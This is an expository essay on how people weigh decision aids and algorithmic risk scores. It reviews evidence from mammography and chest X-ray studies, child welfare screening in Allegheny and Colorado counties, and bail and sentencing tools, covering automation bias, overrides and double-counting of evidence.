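How much someone should trust an alarm depends on how common the condition is. An aid with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones. The table shows how such an aid would classify 1,000 cases.

| | Half the cases are positive | 1% of the cases are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 450 | 9 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
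| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 8.3% |
| Negative cases correctly cleared | 450 | 891 |
| Positive cases missed | 50 | 1 |
| Share of all-clears that are right | 90% | 99.9% |

If *p* is the share of cases that are positive, the share of alarms that are right is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). The aid is the same in both columns, but when 1% of cases are positive, its user should doubt most alarms and can nearly always trust an all-clear. In that case, overriding nine alarms in ten would not be a sign of algorithm aversion.

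Experimenters need enough errors to study, so they usually make an aid's errors far more common than they are in practice. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, and the ChatGPT trial included errors in half its cases. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms that Chen's team chose, and 14 of the 20 it treated as negative showed cancer. Very few women in routine screening have cancer, so a radiologist who came from that work would have been used to all-clears that were almost always right. Trusting all-clears would have caused her very few errors in the clinic but many in the experiment.

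The overall harm depends on both how often the aid is wrong and how people respond when it is. In Chen's experiment, readers' sensitivity fell by about 32 percentage points on the cancers the tool missed. The tool missed 35% of the cancers in that set, so the loss was roughly 11 in every 100 cancers. If a tool missed only 10%, the same behaviour would lose about 3 in 100, and the extra cancers the tool helped readers find could outweigh that loss.

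A trial with naturally occurring errors gives much lower figures. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by the developers of a model for reading lung tissue, reports that the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations made with its help. Only 12 observations met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of the total, but 10% of the observations in which the model was wrong. Somebody deciding whether to buy the model needs the first percentage, while the second is closer to what the planted-error experiments measure.

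People do not necessarily catch errors better at work than in the laboratory. A participant in an experiment who notices several wrong suggestions in an afternoon may become more careful, while someone at work who has seen hundreds of correct ones may stop checking and miss a rare error that the participant would have caught. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures from Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice. That caution is right, but it does not mean that people miss a smaller share of errors in practice.

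Prevalence also changes how people judge cases before they get any advice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study radiologists recalled 81% and cleared only 67%. The researchers think the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and lowered their threshold for recall. The original radiologists also had information about past biopsies and symptoms, which may account for part of the difference.

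When the study radiologists read the set again with AI, they recalled 75% of the women with cancer and cleared 86% of the healthy ones. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed. The 39 misses are weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear, because the AI's threshold came from ordinary screening and moved the radiologists part of the way back towards the standard they would use there. A screening service could hardly recall a third of all healthy women, so radiologists would probably have missed some of those 39 cancers in routine work anyway.

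### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how workers who investigate child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded when a software fault gave them false risk scores. Researchers could not ethically have given them false scores on purpose.

When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health to estimate, for each child, the chance that the child will be placed outside the home and the chance that somebody will report the family again. The tool converts both estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child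 in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

For some time after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been. Most of the displayed scores matched the recalculated ones or were close, but some were far off. The analysis covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out those that staff were legally required to investigate.

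Staff took the tool into account when choosing which reports to investigate. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but among reports that qualified as mandatory on the recalculated score, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The researchers then looked for each kind of error. To find errors of commission, they examined reports that the tool displayed as mandatory. Staff investigated 66% of these reports overall and 57% of those wrongly labelled, so they resisted the false labels somewhat more often but still followed most of them. It is unknown how many of these errors the label caused, because staff might have investigated some of the families without it.

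To study errors of omission, the researchers looked at scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in the same range. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a family that should have had the mandatory label as one that had it.

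This is encouraging, and the opposite of what Chen's team found with missed cancers. But the recalculated scores used later versions of the records, which can change as a case develops, for instance when a different adult turns out to be the suspected abuser. If investigations added information that raised the recalculated scores, the original scores of investigated families would be more likely to look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider such changes less important than the faulty queries.

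It is also unclear whether staff detected the errors. A worker who never looked at the score and judged every report from the call and the records would also appear to correct it. Decisions shifted after the launch, so staff as a group did use the tool, but they may not have used it in the cases where it was wrong. Either way, their access to the original records protected families from the fault. These workers had learned to read those records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well.

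The direction of an error may matter as much as its size. Outside the highest band of scores, staff showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh and were more likely to follow mistakenly light ones for violent offences.

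### Following advice about some people and not others

People may also be more likely to accept an aid's output when it fits a stereotype of the person they are judging. This is called selective adherence, and an average override rate can hide it. A judge who overrides 20% of recommendations for release may do so at the same rate for defendants of every race or mostly for defendants of one race.

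De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. These overrides helped widen the racial gap in detention after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the scores more often, so only part of the wider gap came from individual judges treating black and white defendants differently.

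In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable pattern. After the launch, staff investigated more of the reports that qualified as mandatory for both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. The share investigated did not vary with poverty in the family's neighbourhood. These broad averages would not reveal a few workers with strong biases, or opposing biases that cancelled out, but they suggest that letting staff override a score need not widen racial gaps.

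### How call workers judged a score

Records of decisions do not show how staff recognised a doubtful score. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the same agency. By then the tool also used the broad type of allegation, which it had not used while the fault was present.

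Workers mainly asked whether the score fitted what they had heard on the phone and read in the file, and they looked for what had caused the pattern in the data. For example, repeated reports about a family can raise its score, but some workers had talked to the people involved and concluded that two parents were reporting each other during a dispute. In another case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to result from records counting a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Workers also went against low scores, once sending a report for investigation because of a visiting relative the tool had no information about.

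Some call screeners made a game of guessing the score before the tool displayed it. The guess resembles the first estimate in an advice experiment, and it gave them a way to notice surprising scores. Colleagues also discussed odd scores across the office. One supervisor described a score of 19 when "we don't really see anything on this page" to justify it.

Most workers knew very little about what went into the score. The county had deliberately told them little, to stop them from adjusting the inputs to get the result they wanted. One call screener asked the interviewer how the tool worked. Workers who know this little can notice that a score doesn't fit a family's story, but they are unlikely to work out that a database query has failed.

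Kawakami and colleagues interpret their observations as evidence that workers caught errors by checking scores against other information. The evidence is limited, since they watched call screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions. Many of the other examples are workers' recollections, which may be no more accurate than those of the pilots. Workers would also be likely to remember the scores that seemed wrong to them. If a faulty query erased a family's history and the caller described nothing alarming, the low score would have seemed reasonable to anyone who did not open the records.

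## Whether judges improve on risk scores when they depart from them

Call workers in Allegheny County often had sensible reasons for going against a score, but that does not guarantee better decisions. Criminal courts are a good place to test whether overrides help, because they record who later missed a hearing or faced a new arrest. In one large American city, most bail judges did worse than the score they were overriding, but in Dane County the judge did better than the score would have done alone.

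### Laypeople predicting what defendants did

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 online participants each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimate the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew whether they had done either. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score that the researchers had built from five facts in the profile: age, type of offence, past failures to appear, and the numbers of past arrests and convictions. The profiles also gave race and gender.

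The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome. An estimated risk of 30% scores 0.91 if the predicted event does not happen and 0.51 if it does. The same rule determined participants' bonuses, a practice Hullman and colleagues recommend. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second experiment by Green and Chen, which repeated the task with 1,156 participants, each assessing 40 defendants, and tested several ways of presenting the score.

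| | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 0.750 |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 0.774 |
| People who predicted first, then saw the score and answered again | not tested | 0.782 |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 0.803 |

The score made people more accurate in both experiments, but they would have done better by copying it. In the first experiment, 64% of those who saw the score were less accurate than it was over their 25 cases, and 24% were more accurate, though some of these must have been lucky.

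In the second experiment, 32% of the sampled defendants missed court or had a new arrest, so someone who answered 30% every time would have averaged about 0.78. Participants who saw the score did no better than that, which suggests that much of their gain came from learning how common these outcomes are, rather than which defendants would have them. Participants who predicted before seeing each defendant's score provide some support for this. Their first answers averaged 0.772, well above the 0.750 of people who never saw any scores.

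Telling participants which facts had raised or lowered the risk score made no clear difference compared with showing the score alone. Telling them the outcome after each case reduced accuracy to 0.751, because many reacted to the first outcome by moving their later estimates towards 0% or 100%.

Participants also used the score differently for black and white defendants. When the score was higher than the average unaided estimate in the first experiment, they moved 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it was lower, they moved about 60% of the way for both. These higher scores raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that could be due to chance.

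In Green and Chen's study, participants went above the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race itself had no clear effect on these departures once the researchers accounted for defendants' other characteristics. Participants seem to have raised their estimates because of past arrests and convictions, which were more common among the black defendants and were already included in the score.

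### The missing outcomes of detained defendants

Green and Chen could check every prediction because they used only defendants whom courts had released. Studies of real judges have a problem called selective labels, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, and an algorithm might have released some of them.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. An algorithm that also released 80 would choose those with the lowest risk scores. The judge releases 70 of the same people, but replaces the other ten with ten whom the algorithm would detain.

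| Defendants | Number | Judge | Algorithm | Number who miss court or have a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, judge releases | 70 | Release | Release | 7 |
| Low score, judge detains | 10 | Detain | Release | Unknown |
| High score, judge releases | 10 | Release | Detain | 5 |
| High score, judge detains | 10 | Detain | Detain | Unknown, but not needed |

Of the judge's 80 releases, 12 ended in misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm's rate could be as low as 7 in 80 (9%) or as high as 17 in 80 (21%), depending on how many of the ten low-score defendants whom the judge detained would have committed misconduct if released. She may have detained them because of something worrying that the score left out. If so, assuming that they resemble the 70 low-score defendants she released, of whom 10% committed misconduct, would make the algorithm look too good.

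Other judges' decisions can fill the gap if the court assigns cases more or less at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take only the defendants whom the algorithm would release, here the 80% with the lowest scores. Random assignment means that each judge gets a similar group of them.
2. For each judge, work out what share of this group she released and how many of those she released got into trouble. Suppose the misconduct rate is 11% for judges who release 90% of the group and 11.5% for judges who release 95%.
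3. Extend the line to a judge who releases everyone in the group. Here it reaches 12%, which is the estimated misconduct rate for the algorithm.
4. Compare this with the original judge's rate. She released the same share of all defendants as the algorithm but had a misconduct rate of 15%, so her overrides made things worse.

The estimated rate of 12% among 80 people is about 10 cases of misconduct, and 7 of them came from the people she released. So about 3 of the ten low-score defendants she detained would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 5 of the ten high-score defendants she released in their place.

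Holding the release rate constant matters because some judges are more lenient than the algorithm. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did but released more of them would override many of its recommendations to detain. Yet the defendants she released would have the same misconduct rate as those released by an equally lenient algorithm.

### Sixty-two bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) applied this method to bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The details below come from their 2023 working paper, which covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own risk tool recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for new criminal activity. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time were assigned to judges almost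 at random.

The judges paid attention to the tool, and release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation changed from release to detention. But they also overrode it often, detaining 12% of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining. In Kentucky, recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

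Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges would have had less misconduct among the defendants they released if they had followed the algorithm's ranking at the same release rate, and that 10% would have had more. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5).

This result depends on the comparison between judges. If the researchers had not used it and had allowed for every possible outcome for detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The result depends much less on how far they extended the line. When they extended it only to the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to judges about the remaining defendants, the share was still 87%.

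A more surprising claim is that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That share has a standard error of 14 points, and the claim relies heavily on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would get into trouble if the court released everyone. The actual rate was 15.9% among the 83% whom judges released, which implies a rate of about 9% among the detained. If the 14.7% estimate were one standard error higher, the implied rate among the detained would be about 15%, and judges would appear to do about as well as random release. The finding that they did worse than the algorithm is much more secure.

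Angelova and colleagues also note that the court could have lowered its misconduct rate, which is measured among released defendants, by releasing everybody. Incidents would have risen from about 13 to 15 for every 100 people arrested, but the number of people released would have risen by a larger proportion.

### What set the better judges apart

Better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool used. Experience, party and a background as a prosecutor did not predict which judges did better, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The differences between judges persisted. If one judge's misconduct rate exceeded the algorithm's by one point more than another judge's did in the first half of their cases, it did so by about 0.7 points more in the second half.

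Angelova and colleagues conclude that the judges differed in their use of private information, meaning anything relevant to the outcome that the judge knows and the tool does not use. They compared each judge's actual decisions with decisions predicted from the facts available to the tool. The better judges did better than their predicted decisions, so whatever else they used helped them, while the worse judges did worse. The worse judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither was a strong sign of risk. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which were strong signs of risk.

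The worse judges also seem to have overreacted to dramatic events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. It is hard to see why one person's crime would justify detaining a stranger. The better judges showed no clear change. The difference between the two groups is suggestive but could be due to chance.

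Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the 10% who beat the algorithm, so the researchers put a judge in the "better" group if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some judges in that group probably did worse than the algorithm. The group as a whole had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

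### Sentencing in Virginia

Bail law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing judges also consider other factors, such as how much punishment someone deserves. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened after Virginia's courts began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s. One aim was to keep many low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores, but this did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

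In the working-paper version (Stevenson and Doleac 2019), nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough for the tool to recommend diverting them from incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who scored just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of all the people whom the tool recommended diverting.

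Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing changes in sentences for eligible and ineligible offenders. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed about the same, because judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if this had shifted prison places to the people most likely to reoffend.

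Age is a large part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they had high scores, but judges were systematically lenient with them. After the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

Stevenson and Doleac also found that incarceration made high-risk people less likely to reoffend for up to seven years after sentencing, so a later rise in reoffending did not cancel the benefit of locking them up. Another limit is that reoffending is hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of its variation, though they could still sort many defendants by risk.

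Racial disparities did not clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants with the same score.

### Mistakes and other aims

A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high risk score may know that the defendant is likely to reoffend. Many judges are lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. A departure made for this reason reflects a different aim and should not be counted as a prediction error. In Virginia's simulations, following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what punishment is for, which data on reoffending cannot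 settle.

Not all departures can be explained this way, though. Judges in Virginia used the same discretion to favour both young defendants and white defendants. Leniency towards the young has a long tradition and an argument behind it, but no legitimate aim would justify treating two people with the same score differently because of their race.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail the young, and that earlier research has therefore exaggerated judges' prediction errors. Angelova and colleagues' study of 62 bail judges partly tests this. If leniency towards the young explained its results, judges should have done about as well as the algorithm among defendants of similar age. But at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every age group, and the same was true within groups defined by race, education or seriousness of charge.

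The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was almost the same, at 91%, when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. They did this because judges might care more about violence than about missed hearings. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who did better than the algorithm on one tended to do better on the other.

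These checks do not cover every aim a judge might have. A judge may release a single mother because of her children, or a man because he would lose his job, and the researchers did not compare defendants by family or employment. Judges may also be protecting themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote. But the law in this city did not allow judges to pursue such aims for their own sake, so whatever their reasons, most of these judges did badly at their legal task.

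### The randomised trial in Dane County

These findings don't show whether judges decide better with a score than without one, because all 62 bail judges had the tool. They might have done even worse without it. The Dane County trial tested this directly by giving the judge the PSA printout only in even-numbered cases.

In the trial's interim data, Imai and colleagues found that giving the judge the printout had little overall effect on any of the three outcomes measured after arrest. By their counts, 29.7% of arrested people missed a court date when the judge had the printout, compared with 29.3% when the judge did not. The rates were 27.3% and 28.0% for new criminal activity, and 6.3% and 5.2% for new violent criminal activity. These differences could easily be due to chance. There were tentative signs that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whose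 scores were high.

The printout could have improved the judge's choices about individuals even though the totals were similar. Random assignment allows a check on this despite the selective labels, because the share of reliable people, meaning those who would come to court after signing a bond, should be about the same in both groups. If the printout led the judge to demand cash bail from fewer reliable people, more people in the printout group would get a signature bond and come to court. But 51.1% of people with a printout got a signature bond and missed no court date, compared with 51.6% of those without one. The share who got a signature bond and then missed court was also nearly the same, at 23.3% with a printout and 23.1% without. So the printout did not noticeably reduce cash bail for reliable people or signature bonds for people who then missed court.

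A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the trial: the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. It also found that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made decisions less accurate. (The analysis first appeared in 2024, and later language models may do better.)

The Dane County study and the study of 62 bail judges made different comparisons, so their results may not contradict each other. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. In Dane County, a fixed table turned the score into recommendations, which Imai and colleagues thought might be too severe unless one considers a new crime much worse than a needless stay in jail. A score that ranks people well can still lead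 to many mistakes if its table recommends cash bail too readily, which may be why the recommendations did worse than the judge.

The judges also had different information. In Dane County, the judge had the police account of the arrest and whatever the lawyers added, as well as the score. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. Those judges had little information beyond the score, so they had fewer chances to improve on it.

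### How far the lay experiments predicted this

Green and Chen's participants and most of the 62 bail judges did worse with the score than the score did alone. The experiments also suggested that people could introduce racial disparities by how they used a score, and judges did so in Kentucky and in the Virginia courts that relied on scores most.

The experiments were a poor guide to whether a score would help a judge. A score clearly improved laypeople's predictions, but not the decisions of the judge in Dane County. One likely reason is that laypeople had little idea how often defendants miss court before they saw the score, while a judge who handles such cases every week already knows roughly how often it happens. If much of the laypeople's improvement came from learning this rate, the judge had less to gain from the score.

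Green and Chen warn that results from laypeople may not apply to judges, but their design had other limits that would have remained even with judges. Participants predicted outcomes and did not decide whether to jail anyone, so they had no reason to go easier on a 19-year-old. The researchers used only defendants whom courts had released, which left out the people judges had considered too dangerous or unreliable to release. Apart from race and gender, participants saw only information the score had already used. They could beat the score only by combining the same facts more skilfully, and people seldom beat formulas at that. A judge with information the score leaves out has a better chance, but the experiments did not test this.

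## What people know that the aid does not

A person can improve on a decision aid if she has private information that predicts the outcome and gives it roughly the right weight. Suppose a tool forecasts that a shop will sell 100 loaves tomorrow, but the manager knows that a street festival, which is not in the tool's data, will bring in buyers for another 20. Any order between 100 and 140 is closer to the true figure of 120 than the tool's forecast is. More generally, if the right adjustment is *z* and she adjusts by *k* × *z*, her error is |1 − *k*| times the tool's. She therefore beats the tool whenever *k* is between 0 and 2, which means adjusting in the right direction by less than twice the right amount.

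Her other overrides can outweigh this gain. Suppose she also adds 20 loaves on each of four ordinary days, on hunches unrelated to sales, and the tool's forecast of 100 is correct each time. The festival order removes an error of 20 loaves, but the hunches create errors totalling 80. The shop would do better to follow the tool every day, even though the manager's knowledge of the festival is valuable.

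### The average across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

People with AI did better than people without it, by *g* = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), where *g* is *d* corrected for small samples. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by *g* = 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). This second comparison is slightly too hard, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to include some luck, but that probably explains only part of the shortfall.

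The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI, by *g* = 0.46, when people alone were better than the AI alone, but fell short of the AI by *g* = 0.54 when the AI alone was better. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

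Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. People's habit of moving only about 30% of the way towards advice would produce a similar pattern even if they lacked this skill. If an aid's typical error is 1.5 times the person's and their errors are independent, the best weight on its advice is 1/(1 + 2.25), or 0.31, which is almost exactly the weight people give it. When the aid is much better than the person, people with the same habit lose much of the aid's accuracy.

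The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results where experimenters also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (a gap of *g* = 0.35). The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, and the results mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies show this shortfall, so it does not seem peculiar to older AI.

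In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. People recruited from online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants. The researchers treat both patterns as exploratory, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

Neither synthesis reports whether results differed when people had information that the AI did not use. A low average is therefore weak evidence about people who do have such information, like a doctor who has talked to the patient.

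### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied that kind of information in a study first released in 2023. The details here come from the August 2026 version. 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. With each X-ray, they saw, at random, the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It was private information in the sense used here because the AI, an algorithm published in 2019, used only the image.

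Some radiologists read each patient once. Others read the same patients under all four experimental conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to forget the earlier ones. A third group read each X-ray without the AI and then immediately with it. The radiologists gave a probability for each medical condition, which the researchers compared with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

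The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not significantly reduce the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' opinion. Seeing the clinical history significantly reduced that gap, by 4.0%.

That comparison may slightly overstate the value of the patient's history, because the specialists who set the standard had also read it. If something in the notes misled both them and the radiologists, the radiologists' error would count as an improvement. The AI was also judged against specialists who had seen more than the image. But these conditions usually have no definitive test, and the researchers got similar results with several other ways of setting the standard.

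The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped in some cases and harmed in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted a probability close to 0% that the condition was present, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped when radiologists were unsure and hurt when they had confidently ruled the condition out.

### Counting the same evidence twice

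Someone who used all the evidence correctly would never do worse on average for seeing a prediction, even an uncertain one, since she could give it as little weight as it deserved. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues used a model based on odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

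The "AI evidence" is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. For someone who combines everything correctly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI evidence includes only what the prediction adds to her own reading. The model that fitted the radiologists best had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 9 would multiply them by only about 1.8. Giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own is an error the researchers call automation neglect.

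The radiologists' other error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray and overlapped a great deal. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow is four times as common in patients with it as in those without. The odds of disease start at 1 to 4. A radiologist who notices the shadow multiplies them by 4 to get even odds, or a 50% chance.

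The AI then also gives 50%, based entirely on the same shadow. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she treats the prediction as a second, independent sign, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and reaches 80%. Underweighting the AI reduces this error, and with *b* at 0.26 she reaches only 59%.

Overlap can even make her move in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives 40% instead, because the image also contains a reassuring detail that she missed. If she has no other information, she should lower her estimate from 50% to 40%. But because 40% is well above the usual 20%, she takes it as further evidence of disease and, giving the AI the same low weight as before, raises her estimate to 56%.

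The radiologists made a similar mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, although they should have given lower ones. In 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap reversed the direction in which the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist's estimate, and in those readings seeing the prediction made radiologists less accurate.

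Underweighting alone could not have caused this harm, because someone who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and gains something from it. The usual remedy for underweighting, persuading people to rely on the aid more, could therefore make the harm worse. In the last example, a radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still treated the two readings as independent would reach 73%, even further from the correct 40%.

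The researchers estimated that an ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. In practice, radiologists combined the two badly, so it was usually best to give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see the AI's prediction. For cloudy areas in the lungs, almost every case would go to the AI alone if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If the cost were very high, radiologists would take part in about half the cases, mostly without the AI.

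These conclusions describe radiologists' present habits. The participants had written instructions, a video and fifty example cases, but lacked long experience with this AI. Even so, 48% of them improved with it. Years of experience and unaided accuracy did not predict who improved. A later analysis by Martin, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy.

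### A score that leaves out the current allegation

In child protection, the aid's information and the worker's can overlap less. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool similar to the one in Allegheny County scored each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. It used past records, mainly of the family's earlier contact with the agency, but not the allegation in the current report, which the team heard read aloud before looking at the score.

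The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Teams could see the score for a randomly chosen group of households but not for the rest. A household stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again, so the trial compared having the tool throughout with not having it at all. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could have seen it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, so they did not have to judge the agency by its own decisions. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries and drug exposure, into an index. The index averaged 0.05 standard deviations lower for children in the group with scores (*p* = 0.046). Their hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower (*p* = 0.068).

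This is promising, but the statistical evidence is not strong. The researchers registered the six measures in advance, but not a way of combining them, and none of the six reached the usual 5% threshold on its own. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, the weakest with a *p*-value of 0.10. The researchers did not detect any change in how often people reported the children again or the agency removed them from home, though the trial was too small to detect moderate changes in removals.

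More surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more families overall with the tool, and the share of children they investigated stayed about the same at every score. Yet investigations shifted towards children whose hospital records later showed harm. If reliance had been measured by how far decisions moved towards high scores, the teams would have appeared to ignore the tool.

Notes from team meetings offer a possible explanation. When the score was available, teams seem to have talked more about information it did not contain, such as who was living with the family and what had changed since earlier reports. Workers could already look up nearly everything that went into the score, but having the family's history summarized may have left them more time and attention for the new allegation and for whether an investigation would help. A family with a very high score may have been investigated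 only months earlier, so another visit might add little.

The limited overlap may be one reason why the tool helped here while the AI did not help radiologists on average. The AI's assessment is based on the same image the radiologist sees, whereas a social worker who hears a new allegation has evidence that could not have influenced the score. She can treat the allegation and the score as separate evidence with little double-counting. This remains a conjecture because the settings differ in other ways too. The social workers decided in groups and knew what the score summarised.

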